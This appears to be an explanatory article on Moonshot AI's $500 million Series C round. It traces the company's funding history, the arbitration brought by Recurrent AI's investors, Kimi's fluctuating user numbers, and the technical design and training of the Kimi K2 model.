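# Moonshot AI's $500 million Series C at a $4.3 billion valuation

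## The deal in brief and the background needed to follow it

On 31 December 2025 Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive of the Chinese artificial intelligence company Moonshot AI, told his staff in a letter that the company had raised $500 million in a Series C, its third lettered round of selling shares to private investors. The investment firm IDG Capital led the round with $150 million. Existing backers also took part, including Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, and the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent. The deal valued Moonshot at $4.3 billion. Yang wanted the money for more computing power and faster work on Kimi K3, the company's next large language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it). The Chinese technology outlet LatePost first reported the round, and TechNode (2025) summarised its report in English the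 same day.

The letter and LatePost's report both date from 31 December 2025. Much of the English coverage came out a few hours later, in the new year, so the round is easy to mistake for a January 2026 event. Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026) went online at 1:21 a.m. Beijing time on 1 January, and SiliconANGLE (2026) followed that day.

Most of this coverage traces back to LatePost. SiliconANGLE relied on the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that Alibaba owns. The Post's article, which the Malaysian paper The Star carried as *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round*, credits LatePost and adds that Moonshot declined to comment. The $500 million figure is better sourced than the $4.3 billion valuation. Pandaily's *Kimi Raises $500M in Series C, Cash Reserves Exceed RMB 10 Billion* attributes the $500 million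 to Yang's letter, but it attributes the lead investor's name, and apparently the valuation, to unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The round was small by the standards of late 2026. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, and by October another private round had valued the company at around $50 billion, according to Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*. That is more than eleven times its December 2025 valuation.

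### Moonshot, its founder and the six tigers

Yang started Moonshot in Beijing in March 2023 with Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, his classmates at Tsinghua University and bandmates in a student rock group. The company's Chinese name, Yuè Zhī Ànmiàn, means "dark side of the moon". It comes from Yang's favourite Pink Floyd album, as ChinaTechNews notes in *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The founders launched the company on the album's fiftieth anniversary.

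Yang, born in 1992, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019 and worked at Google Brain and Meta during his studies. Researchers know him mainly for two 2019 papers on the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all large language models use.

Ordinary transformers at the time processed text in blocks of fixed length and carried nothing over from one block to the next. *Transformer-XL* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had the network store its intermediate results from one block and use them while processing the next. The fifth word of one block would then have had the same position number as the fifth word of the next, so the model recorded the distance between words instead of their absolute positions. It could use connections between words 450% further apart than an ordinary transformer could, and it ran up to 1,800 times faster in evaluation.

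The second paper, *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019), dealt with how a model learns. One standard method trained a network to predict each word only from the words before it. BERT, the leading model of the day, was instead trained to fill in hidden words (15% of the text, for example) using the words on both sides. But BERT predicted each hidden word independently of the other hidden words. XLNet predicts one word at a time, as in the standard method, but varies the order in which it predicts them. A four-word sentence allows 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Training draws from these at random, so over many draws the network learns to predict each word from words on either side of it, while the sentence stays in its normal sequence. XLNet outperformed BERT on 20 tasks under comparable conditions.

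Yang then worked with Huawei on an early version of its PanGu model in 2020 and led a team on the Wu Dao model at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. In Moonshot's first months, before it had a product, investors probably had little to judge beyond this record.

Moonshot released a chatbot in October 2023 called Kimi, after Yang's English nickname. It could handle up to 200,000 Chinese characters in one conversation. Transformer-XL had also dealt with long texts, but that does not mean Kimi used the 2019 method. Moonshot has since given the name to its language models as well, so "Kimi" can mean either the chatbot or the model series that includes K1.5, K2 and K3.

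Chinese commentators count Moonshot among the "six little tigers", a group of large-model developers named after the four Asian tiger economies. English reports usually call them "AI tigers". The other five are Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax, Baichuan, 01.AI and StepFun. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, is not one of them. All six tigers were valued at more than $1 billion by early 2024, often with money from the same few technology companies. Moonshot also has a personal tie to Zhipu, whose co-founder Tang Jie was Yang's academic adviser at Tsinghua.

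By the time of the Series C, the six no longer shared much of a strategy. Zhipu and MiniMax were preparing to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong. Baichuan had turned to healthcare and 01.AI to legal and gaming products, according to an AI-generated digest that Caixin attached to its article. Moonshot was still using private money to build general-purpose models, the most expensive of these businesses.

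### How a venture round works

In a venture round, a company creates new shares and sells them to investors it chooses. The company receives the money, whereas it receives nothing when an early shareholder sells existing shares to someone else. Rounds usually start with a "seed" and continue with Series A, B, C and so on, but no authority defines the letters, and one company's Series C can be a hundred times the size of another's.

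The lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms and often invests the most. Others then join at the same price. If investors offer more money than the company set out to raise, the round is oversubscribed, and the company can sell more shares, reduce each investor's portion or ask for a higher price. Yang described Moonshot's round as significantly oversubscribed. Oversubscription is evidence of demand only at the price offered, because almost any round will be oversubscribed if the price is low enough.

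Two formulas cover most of the arithmetic:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + new money

new investor's share = investment ÷ post-money valuation

A hypothetical company has 8 million shares and agrees with investors that it is worth $160 million before they put anything in. This pre-money valuation sets the share price at $160 million ÷ 8 million = $20. To raise $40 million, the company issues 2 million new shares. There are now 10 million shares at $20 each, so the post-money valuation is $200 million, the original $160 million plus the $40 million of new cash. The new investors together own 40 ÷ 200 = 20%. A lead investor that supplied $24 million of the $40 million owns 12%.

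A founder who held 4 million shares has gone from owning 50% of the company to owning 40%, which investors call dilution. At the agreed price, the founder's shares are worth $80 million both before and after the deal, but the founder loses some control and has a smaller claim on future gains.

An easy mistake is to divide by the pre-money figure, which would give the new investors 25%. Many press reports also don't say whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, so two reports of the invented round could give $160 million and $200 million and both be right. Pandaily reports that Moonshot's $4.3 billion is a post-money figure.

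Valuations like this also deserve some caution, even when the arithmetic is correct. A few investors have paid a certain price for a small stake, and the valuation applies that price to every share, though nobody has offered to buy the whole company for that sum. The investors' shares are also usually better than the rest, because venture investors tend to receive preferred shares. These commonly give them first claim on the proceeds if the company fails or is sold for a low price, a protection that the ordinary shares of founders and staff lack.

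### Why large models need so much capital

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's predictions improve. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The work of training comes down to simple arithmetic on decimal numbers, and one such operation is a FLOP. For the total, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

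The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

One example is K2, the model Moonshot was selling at the time of the Series C. *Kimi K2* (2025), the company's technical report, lists 1.04 trillion parameters. Much of the network is split into 384 "experts", and each token goes to only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. About 32 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token, and only these count in the formula. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

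To estimate the run's cost, suppose that an Nvidia H800, the kind of chip Moonshot used, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would then need about 2.1 million chip-hours, or six weeks on 2,000 chips, and cost a little over $4 million. Different assumptions could double or halve that figure, but it would remain around one per cent of $500 million.

So the final training run of a model like K2 does not by itself explain a round of this size. Part of the explanation is that the next model is meant to be bigger. For a given amount of compute, developers must choose between more parameters and more tokens. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of A.X K1, a Korean model with 519 billion parameters, added up the FLOP available and then settled on a balance between the two. Doubling both takes four times the compute. K3 has 2.8 trillion total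 parameters, nearly three times as many as K2.

Research before the final training run takes another share. While preparing K2, Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with an existing method and saw certain internal values climb past 1,000, a level that can ruin a run, so it devised a fix. Other small-scale experiments indicated that the layout Moonshot chose could reach the same quality with 1.69 times less compute than a layout with a sixth as many experts. No customer used these test models, but without them the final run would have been riskier and probably more expensive.

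In a study of MiniMax and Z.ai, the research group Epoch AI compares each company's total compute spending with the estimated cost of its final training runs. It matches the spending with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for the work several months before release. A start-up therefore needs the cash well before the model can earn anything. Banks rarely lend on such terms, so the start-up has to raise the money by selling shares.

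Moonshot had only about 300 staff in 2026, but those who can run training on this scale have other offers. Apple tried to recruit Yang himself in 2019.

Serving users also costs money, and the cost grows with use. A company trains each model once, but every question a user asks requires more computation, and the amount varies widely. To estimate how many requests the world's newest Nvidia chips could handle, Epoch AI modelled them all running K2.6, a later Kimi model. It assumed 8,000 tokens of input for a general request and up to 128,000 for an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps, with a 1,000-token answer in each case. A company whose customers move from chatting to agents can therefore face up to sixteen times as much input per request, even with no new users.

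Moonshot also releases K2 and K3 as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters for free and run or modify them. This has brought the company users and a reputation abroad. But other firms can also sell access to a Kimi model without paying to train it, so Moonshot's investors are betting that it can earn a return on models its competitors can host too.

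## The first rounds, 2023 to 2024, and the dispute with earlier investors

Moonshot had raised at least $1.5 billion before the Series C, more than half of it from Alibaba. Yang's departure from his previous company led to a legal dispute with its investors, which was still open in October 2026.

### Four rounds in fourteen months

Moonshot AI first raised money in June 2023, three months after Yang started the company. HongShan (formerly Sequoia China), the early-stage investor ZhenFund and IDG Capital bought shares in this "angel" round, a common name for the earliest outside investment. IDG Capital went on to lead the Series C two and a half years later. Pandaily's *Founder of Moonshot AI Cashed out Tens of Millions of USD* puts the angel round at 2 billion yuan, or about $280 million, which is probably too high. Sun (2024) reported for the Chinese outlet TMTPost that in October 2023 Yang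 gave nearly 2 billion yuan as the total from all investors so far. By then Meituan's investment arm had already led a second round, in July. The more usual figure for the angel round, a little over $200 million, fits Yang's total better. It would leave less than $80 million for the July round, whose size nobody has disclosed.

Free Malaysia Today's *Alibaba leads record deal to create US$2.5bil China AI firm* (2024), a Bloomberg report, gives the valuation at the first funding as $300 million. If that were post-money, investors who put in $200 million would have bought two-thirds of the company. It makes more sense as a pre-money figure, which would put the post-money valuation at about $500 million and give the investors 40%.

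In February 2024 Alibaba led a round of more than $1 billion, joined by HongShan, Meituan, the social media company Xiaohongshu and the investment firm Monolith. The reported valuation of $2.5 billion includes the new money, since The Information put the company's value before the investment at about $1.5 billion.

Tencent, Gaorong Capital and Alibaba were among the investors who put over $300 million into Moonshot AI in August 2024, in what TechNode (2024) calls a Series B. TechNode gives the valuation as $3 billion after the investment, but The Information, writing while Tencent was still in talks, reported $3 billion before it. Adding the new $300 million gives the $3.3 billion that other outlets report, so TechNode most likely mislabeled the pre-money valuation as post-money.

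| Round | Amount | Valuation | Main investors | New investors' share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angel, June 2023 | Over $200 million | $300 million, probably pre-money | HongShan, ZhenFund, IDG Capital | About 40% |
| Series A1, July 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Meituan | Unknown |
| February 2024 | Over $1 billion | $2.5 billion post-money | Alibaba, HongShan, Meituan, Xiaohongshu, Monolith | About 40% |
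| August 2024 | Over $300 million | $3.3 billion post-money | Tencent, Gaorong Capital, Alibaba | About 9% |

The eightfold increase in valuation from $300 million to $2.5 billion in eight months includes the cash that investors added. An early investor's gain depends on the change from one round's post-money value to the next round's pre-money value. That change was from about $500 million to $1.5 billion, or roughly threefold, and somewhat less after accounting for the July round. The same calculation gives a 20% rise between February and August 2024.

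### Alibaba's cloud credits

The Financial Times reported that Alibaba invested $800 million in Moonshot, just under half of it in the form of cloud credits, which are prepaid computing services. The article, which Futu carried as *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, cited two people familiar with the deal. Alibaba declined to comment.

Microsoft and Amazon had made similar deals with American AI companies, but they transferred cash, which the start-ups agreed to spend on their investors' servers. Alibaba never transferred the credit portion. It put the money into an escrow account, which holds funds for an agreed purpose, and could count it as its own revenue.

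The $1 billion headline figure therefore overstates the cash that Moonshot received. If the credits came to $380 million, about $620 million was cash. The cash portion may have been smaller, because Xiaohongshu was offering some start-ups promotion on its platform in exchange for shares, but the Financial Times did not say whether Moonshot was one of them.

Still, a developer of large models would have spent much of its cash on computing anyway. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier for K2, $380 million would rent a little over 20,000 chips for a year.

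Credits can also make a valuation look higher than the price the investor paid. If each dollar of computing at list price cost Alibaba 70 cents to provide, for example, its $380 million of credits would have cost it $266 million, and its whole stake $686 million instead of $800 million. But US export controls had made advanced chips scarce in China, and few companies could offer a cluster of 10,000 of them. "Providing compute is actually more valuable than cash," one Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times. So Moonshot may have valued the credits at their full price even if they cost Alibaba less.

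Alibaba received Moonshot shares for its money, and its cloud business could also report revenue when Moonshot spent that money on Alibaba's servers. This revenue came from real computing, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to an unconnected customer would be, because Alibaba had supplied the money. The revenue was welcome because the cloud unit's quarterly growth had averaged single digits since 2022, and the unit owned Nvidia chips that would lose value once the next generation came out.

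Moonshot gave up some freedom to choose its cloud supplier, because it could not spend the credits with a cheaper one. One person with knowledge of such deals told the Financial Times that start-ups relying on the big internet companies for funding had less power to negotiate cloud prices. Moonshot was still renting a large part of its computing from Alibaba in July 2026, when The Next Web reported that Alibaba expects the companies it backs to use its cloud.

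Alibaba invested about $0.8 billion in Moonshot preferred stock in the year to March 2024, for a stake of approximately 36%, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024). The entry does not separate cash from credits.

Alibaba's 36% stake doesn't quite match the $2.5 billion valuation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Alibaba Becomes Major Shareholder in 'China's OpenAI' Moonshot*, $800 million for 36% implies a value of about $2.2 billion, whereas at $2.5 billion it would buy only 32%. Rounding could account for some of the gap. Alibaba may also have paid less for some of its shares by buying them earlier in the year or from existing shareholders, who often accept a discount.

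### Why investors paid

Kimi's main attraction was the amount of text it could read at once. Users of ordinary chatbots had to split a long contract into pieces, and the model could not compare a clause in one piece with a definition in another. Kimi's original limit of 200,000 characters was the highest of any commercial model at the time, according to TechNode. Moonshot raised it to 2 million characters in early 2024. Yang saw this capacity as a new form of computer memory, according to a profile in Caixin Global (2026).

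Kimi ranked third among Chinese AI products by traffic in February 2024, according to Similarweb data reported by TechNode, and its average daily users grew by 101.9%. TechNode calls this year-on-year growth, but Kimi had not existed a year earlier, so the comparison is probably with the month before. On 20 March "Kimi concept stocks" was a trending topic on the social network Weibo. Moonshot was not publicly traded, so people were buying shares in listed companies they associated with it. By November 2024 Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users, though it lost many of them the following year.

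Most of this growth came too late to explain the February round, whose investors had seen at most a few months of promising results. They were probably paying for Yang's record and the long-text feature, and Alibaba probably also wanted a cloud customer. The August investors had much better evidence of demand, yet they paid only 20% more per share.

By May 2024, Tencent was considering the investment as a way to connect Moonshot more closely with Tencent's messaging app, WeChat, according to Sun (2024) in *Humans Finds AI Not Trustworthy*.

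Foreign investors such as Tiger Global and SoftBank had competed to fund the previous generation of Chinese AI start-ups, which peaked between 2017 and 2019. By 2024, tension between the United States and China and a weak Chinese venture capital market had left companies like Moonshot more dependent on China's big internet companies.

### Contested reports of founder share sales

In April 2024 the Chinese outlet Jiemian reported that Yang had sold some of his own shares for tens of millions of dollars after the Alibaba round. The best-known figure is around $40 million. According to Pandaily's summary, it came from an industry investor who told Jiemian of rumours that the founder "and related individuals" had taken out that much. On 24 April Moonshot denied that Yang had made $40 million by selling shares (Yicai Global, 2024).

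Jiemian's sources also said that the round included sales of existing shares. This weaker claim is quite plausible and would help explain how Alibaba got 36% for $800 million, but it does not show who sold. The denial, at least as Yicai Global reports it, also does not rule out a sale for a smaller sum.

Company registration data cannot settle the question. Pandaily cites a 79% stake for Yang in Moonshot's Beijing company at a time when Alibaba held 36% of Moonshot. These stakes total more than 100%, so they must be in different companies. Investors own Moonshot's offshore parent, and the Beijing company has a separate list of shareholders. Yang could therefore have sold shares in the parent without any change in the Beijing register.

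Even if the rumour was true, $40 million was only 1.6% of a company worth $2.5 billion. Critics objected mostly to the timing. The investor quoted by Jiemian thought it rare for anyone to take out so much in a company's first year.

### The dispute over Recurrent AI

Yang founded his first company, Recurrent AI, in 2016 with Zhang Yutao and Chen Qicong. It makes AI software for marketing and customer service and raised nearly $100 million, according to Caixin Global, from investors including HongShan, ZhenFund, Boyu Capital and GSR Ventures. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Yang wanted to build general-purpose models. He and Zhang Yutao left in early 2023 to start Moonshot, where Zhang Yutao became chief technology officer. Chen remained Recurrent's chief executive.

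Venture investors commonly require the founders they back to work full-time for the company, so Yang and Zhang Yutao needed waivers from Recurrent's investors.

DoNews' *IPO前夜，月之暗面还埋着一颗7亿美元的雷* (2026) summarises the account Yang gave in December 2024. According to Yang, he and Chen agreed in February 2023, apparently by word of mouth at first, that Moonshot would be an independent company and would give Recurrent some of its shares for free. The stake was 9.5%. Yang also gave up half of his Recurrent shares without payment. When the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank left Recurrent short of cash, he helped it sell some of its Moonshot shares. He said that Recurrent's board had signed the necessary resolutions, and that written agreements covered the shares, the waivers and future cooperation.

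Zhu Xiaohu, also known as Allen Zhu, the managing partner of GSR Ventures, disputes much of this. *GSR Ventures Partner Responds to Arbitration Over Moonshot AI Spin-Off* (Sun, 2024) describes a social media post in which he argued that Moonshot began as an internal project that Recurrent had supported for more than two years. He said the shareholders had never properly approved the spin-off and that the board signed its resolution only in January 2024, more than half a year late.

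If Zhu has the date right, Moonshot had raised money twice before the resolution existed, and Alibaba's round followed within weeks. Recurrent had worked on language models before 2023, including Huawei's PanGu. That gives some support to Zhu's description of Moonshot's origins, but it does not show that Kimi uses anything Recurrent owned.

Zhu's most serious accusation is against Zhang Yutong (not Zhang Yutao). She was a managing partner at GSR who had invested in Recurrent, and she reportedly helped bring Alibaba into the February 2024 round. According to Zhu, she secretly held 9 million Moonshot shares, or 14% of the company, compared with the 9.5% that Recurrent received. He said this breached her fiduciary duty, the legal obligation to put the interests of GSR's fund investors and Recurrent's shareholders ahead of her own, and that GSR dismissed her for it. He also argued that her conflict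 of interest could invalidate the board's resolution.

Yang replied that the shares were payment for her long-term contribution as a co-founder of Moonshot. A person close to the company told Beijing Business Today that she would receive them over four years (*追踪｜杨植麟“另起炉灶”之争，月之暗面未明之事*, 新浪网, 2026). That would be normal for someone joining a start-up, but it does not settle whether she should have told GSR and Recurrent's other shareholders.

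Recurrent's lawyers later wrote that she had left its board in 2022. If so, it is hard to see how her conflict could have invalidated a resolution the board signed in January 2024, unless she still had some influence over the decision.

In November 2024, five of Recurrent's seven investors, including GSR and Boyu, began arbitration against Yang and Zhang Yutao at the Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre. Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Responds to Founder Yang Zhilin Being Taken to Arbitration* also lists Recurrent as a claimant. The founders' lawyers replied that the case had no basis in law or fact.

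Reports disagree about who some of the claimants were. Sun includes HongShan, which seems unlikely because HongShan had also invested in Moonshot. Investors with shares in both companies had already gained from the spin-off, whereas GSR's only claim on Moonshot was through Recurrent.

In December 2024 Zhu said he was willing to drop his claims against Yang and the founding team, and that he mainly wanted a public apology from Zhang Yutong. But the case went ahead, and TechNode (2025) reported that by late February 2025 both sides had paid their fees and the arbitration centre had formed a tribunal. Yang had offered to give up some shares, but fewer than the investors wanted.

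On 11 March 2026, Recurrent's lawyers wrote to Moonshot's investors, accusing Yang and Zhang Yutao of making false statements to Recurrent's investors and enriching themselves at its expense. They also alleged, without offering evidence, that someone had moved servers with important language-model data to a Moonshot subsidiary without permission, according to DoNews' *估值升至500亿美元，月之暗面为赴港上市“排雷”？*. Reuters, which saw the letter, could not verify the allegations. 金融界's summary of the Reuters report, *消息称月之暗面CEO杨植麟等高管正谈判 拟在IPO前和解股东纠纷* (2026), notes that Yang has previously denied wrongdoing and that he and Zhang Yutao are still directors of Recurrent's holding company.

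Recurrent and its investors want compensation equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares. That and the 9.5% Recurrent received at the start add up to exactly 20%, so they may be asking to roughly double the original allotment.

Reuters' sources valued the claim at more than $700 million, based on a Moonshot valuation of about $30 billion in June 2026. That implies a stake of about 2.3%, which would be worth more than $1 billion at October's valuation of around $50 billion. Without dilution, a 10.5% stake would have been worth over $3 billion in June. By the figures in the table, the original shareholders kept about 60% of the company after the angel round, 60% of that after February 2024 and 91% of the remainder after August. This would have reduced a 10.5% stake to about 3.4%, and later rounds diluted it further.

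AsiaOne's *Moonshot execs in talks to settle dispute with shareholder* (2026) reported on 12 October, citing Reuters, that Yang and Zhang Yutao were in talks to settle the dispute before Moonshot's planned Hong Kong IPO. Moonshot's other investors will lose nothing if the two men pay with their own shares, as Yang offered to do in 2025, but if the company issues new shares instead, everyone's stake will shrink, including those bought in the Series C.

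## From falling user numbers to Kimi K2, late 2024 to November 2025

In October 2024, two months after Tencent and other investors had put $300 million into the company, Moonshot AI reportedly spent 199 million yuan, or about $27 million, on advertising Kimi. At that rate, ads would have used up the round in eleven months. Kimi had no paid plans, so the new users brought in no revenue. TMTPost's *Moonshot AI Halts Advertising Campaigns Amid DeepSeek Craze* ranks Kimi 16th among advertisers in China's app market that month. The largest, the shopping company Pinduoduo, spent 1.159 billion yuan. Spending by all AI apps, including ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao, had passed 300 million yuan by 29 October, so Kimi may have accounted for up to two-thirds of it.

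### How many users Kimi gained and lost

The ads seem to have worked at first. The research firm QuestMobile put Kimi's monthly active users at 4.6 million in June 2024 and about 22 million in November, according to Peng's *China's AI App Monthly Active Users Hit 100 Million in November*. Kimi therefore gained about 3.5 million users a month. If October's advertising bill was typical, each additional user cost Moonshot about 57 yuan, or $8. This figure is rough because some of those people would have come without the ads.

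Moonshot's own count was much higher. Sun (2024), in *Kimi Garners 36 Million MAUs; Launches New Math Reasoning Model*, reported more than 36 million monthly users by October, a number that TMTPost attributes to Yang. Kimi is unlikely to have lost 14 million users in one month while QuestMobile was reporting rapid growth, so the gap probably comes from different counting methods. Moonshot can count everyone who reaches its servers, including people who use Kimi in a web browser, whereas an outside firm has to estimate usage and may cover only the phone app.

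Estimates for 2025 also differ. Pandaily's *Kimi Nears $600 Million Funding Round, IDG Reportedly to Join* gives about 27 million monthly users in September 2025. Other estimates, whose origin is less clear, range from 10 to 15 million. In QuestMobile's ranking of China's standalone AI apps that September, Yuanbao came third with around 33 million users, according to Parameter, so Kimi must have had fewer.

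| Monthly users, QuestMobile (millions) | June 2024 | November 2024 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 27.5 | 56 | 157 | 172 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 143 | 145 |
| Yuanbao | – | – | – | 33 |
| Kimi | 4.6 | 22 | – | Below 33 |

A fall from 36 million users, by Moonshot's own count, to between 10 and 15 million, which are probably outside estimates, would be a loss of 58% to 72%. Starting from QuestMobile's 22 million, the loss would be 32% to 55%. Kimi clearly lost ground, since Doubao tripled its users over the same period, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

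### DeepSeek and the end of the advertising race

Moonshot's competitors could advertise for longer and promote their chatbots in their own huge apps. Chen Yan, QuestMobile's research director, told Peng that ByteDance had a big advantage because its video app Douyin had more than 700 million monthly users. By April 2025, China Innovation Watch's *AI apps battle for China's mobile mindshare* (2025) was describing a contest between Doubao, Yuanbao and Quark, all with aggressive ad budgets, and referring to "Kimi's collapse". Tencent and Alibaba, which owned Yuanbao and Quark respectively, were also shareholders in Moonshot.

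Chen thought users tended to settle on the leading apps, but that a lesser-known app could still succeed unexpectedly. Peng's article appeared on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek let people use R1 for free and published its parameters. DeepSeek had no popular app in which to promote it, yet by August its chatbot had 143 million monthly users, according to Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*.

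Moonshot had released its own reasoning model, Kimi K1.5, on the same day as R1. The company claimed that K1.5 matched OpenAI's o1, then the best-known reasoning model, in mathematics and coding. But Moonshot kept K1.5's parameters private, and DeepSeek got nearly all the attention.

Moonshot then stopped its advertising campaigns. People familiar with the decision told TMTPost that interest in DeepSeek had drawn users to AI products in general, so Kimi was growing without ads. That may have been true for a few weeks, but it fits badly with the losses that followed. Paying $8 for a user probably made little sense once that user could switch to a better-known free chatbot. All of the other five tigers except StepFun also cut or paused their advertising.

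### A change of course

Yang had begun to change the company's research before R1 came out. In November 2024 Moonshot introduced k0-math, a model for mathematical problems. KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder* describes how Yang, who had long argued for ever larger models, now put more weight on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and becomes more likely to use the approaches that succeed. k0-math could solve difficult problems but sometimes solved easy ones in needlessly complicated ways.

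After R1, Moonshot also began to release more of its models with open weights. It published Kimi-VL, a small model that can also read images, in April 2025 and Kimi-Dev, a coding model, in June. Kimi-Dev was a further-trained version of a Qwen model from Alibaba, a Moonshot shareholder, so Moonshot was still partly building on Alibaba's work.

Unlike the people who had seen Kimi's ads, developers could test a free download and, if it worked well, might pay Moonshot to run the model for them. Coding and agents suited this plan because a single task can use a great many tokens, and Moonshot charges developers by the token. The licence of the later K2 Thinking model also provides some free publicity. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records*, companies must display the Kimi K2 name prominently if a product using the model has more than 100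 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month.

### What was new in Kimi K2

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Its design closely follows DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. Both have 61 layers and use a mixture of experts, in which a small part of the network scores the experts for each token and passes the token to the highest-scoring ones. Both models send each token to eight experts, chosen from 384 in K2 and 256 in DeepSeek-V3. K2 therefore has 54% more parameters in total, but about an eighth fewer are active for any one token.

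Small-scale experiments in Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* suggest that adding experts brings smaller and smaller gains. To reach the same quality, Kimi K2's layout of 48 experts for every active one needed about 28% less compute than a layout with 16, but only about 13% less than one with 32, which is DeepSeek-V3's ratio.

The saving applies to computation but not memory, because the computer has to keep every expert loaded for the next token. At the two bytes per parameter that Moonshot used in training, K2 takes up about 2 terabytes, the combined memory of 26 Nvidia H800 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company that serves thousands of customers can spread the cost of the chips across them, but few individuals can run the model, even though the download is free.

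Moonshot also reduced the computation K2 needs for long tasks by giving it 64 attention heads per layer, compared with 128 in DeepSeek-V3. Attention heads are parallel sets of calculations that a transformer uses to compare each token with earlier ones. Doubling the number of heads would have reduced K2's prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, but raised the computation needed to run the model on a 128,000-token input by 83%. Agents often work with inputs that long, since every file they open and every result they receive adds to the text.

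Moonshot also tried to get more out of its training text. Good text is scarce, and a model learns less from a passage each time it is repeated. In one test, an early version of K2 trained ten times on the same wiki text answered 23.8% of the questions in a factual quiz correctly. When another model rewrote the text in ten different ways and K2 was trained once on each version, it scored 28.9%. For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice.

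### MuonClip and the problem it solved

An optimiser is the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. Most developers use AdamW. Moonshot chose a newer optimiser, Muon, which adjusts a whole grid of parameters together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns in the latest text do not dominate the adjustment. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, models trained with Muon learned substantially more from the same number of tokens.

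Muon had a weakness that became serious in large models. Each attention head computes a score that determines how much attention an earlier token gets. It multiplies a list of numbers for the current token, the query, by a list for the earlier token, the key, and adds up the products. In a few heads these scores kept growing, passing 1,000 in the 53-billion-parameter test model. The network converts scores into shares of attention with an exponential function, so a lead of only 10 points gives one token about 22,000 times the share of another. With leads in the hundreds, a head attends to a single token, training can barely correct it, and the whole run can become unstable.

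Existing remedies did not help much. One caps the scores after the network computes them, but the queries and keys that produce them can keep growing. Another rescales the queries and keys, which does not work with the compressed form of attention that K2 shares with DeepSeek-V3.

Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the parameters that produce the queries and keys. After each training step it checks the highest score S in every head. If S is above 100, it shrinks that head's parameters:

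new query and key parameters = old parameters × √(100 ÷ S)

For example, if the highest score is 400, the factor is √(100 ÷ 400) = ½. This halves both the query and the key, so their product falls to a quarter and the score becomes 100. Heads whose highest score is 100 or less stay unchanged. The procedure differs slightly for the parts of the key that several heads share. Moonshot uses the name MuonClip for Muon combined with QK-Clip.

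In K2's training run, the highest score quickly reached 100 and stayed there until about 30% of the way through, when it fell to a normal level without further intervention. The prediction error never jumped suddenly during training on 15.5 trillion tokens. Such jumps can be expensive, because engineers may have to return to an earlier saved copy of the model and repeat days of work.

### Training K2 to use tools

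Unlike a model that only writes text, an agent fixing a program has to open the files, change them and run the tests. The internet contains few step-by-step records of such work, so Moonshot produced its own.

Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools from GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used language models to invent over 20,000 more. It then generated thousands of agents with different sets of tools, and gave each agent tasks with listed criteria for success. Other models played the users and simulated the tools' responses, including occasional failures. Another model judged each attempt, and Moonshot trained K2 only on the successful ones.

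Simulating tool use produces many examples cheaply, but a simulated tool can behave differently from a real one, and a model acting as judge can approve bad work. Moonshot acknowledged that simulation has limits and added real computing environments for programming tasks, which are graded by automatic pass-or-fail tests. It could run more than 10,000 of these environments at once.

Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, K2 received a reward when a checker confirmed its answer. For writing and other tasks with no single right answer, K2 acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its responses and ranking them. Moonshot kept updating this critic on tasks with checkable answers to keep its rankings reliable. It also set a length limit for each type of task and penalised answers that exceeded it, because reinforcement learning tends to make models write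 more than customers want to pay for.

Moonshot's results from July 2025, in per cent, were as follows.

| Test | K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software, one attempt) | 65.8 | 38.8 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 53.7 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 47.4 |
| Tau2 telecom (customer service with tools) | 65.8 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 57.0 |
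| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, text only) | 4.7 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 7.1 |

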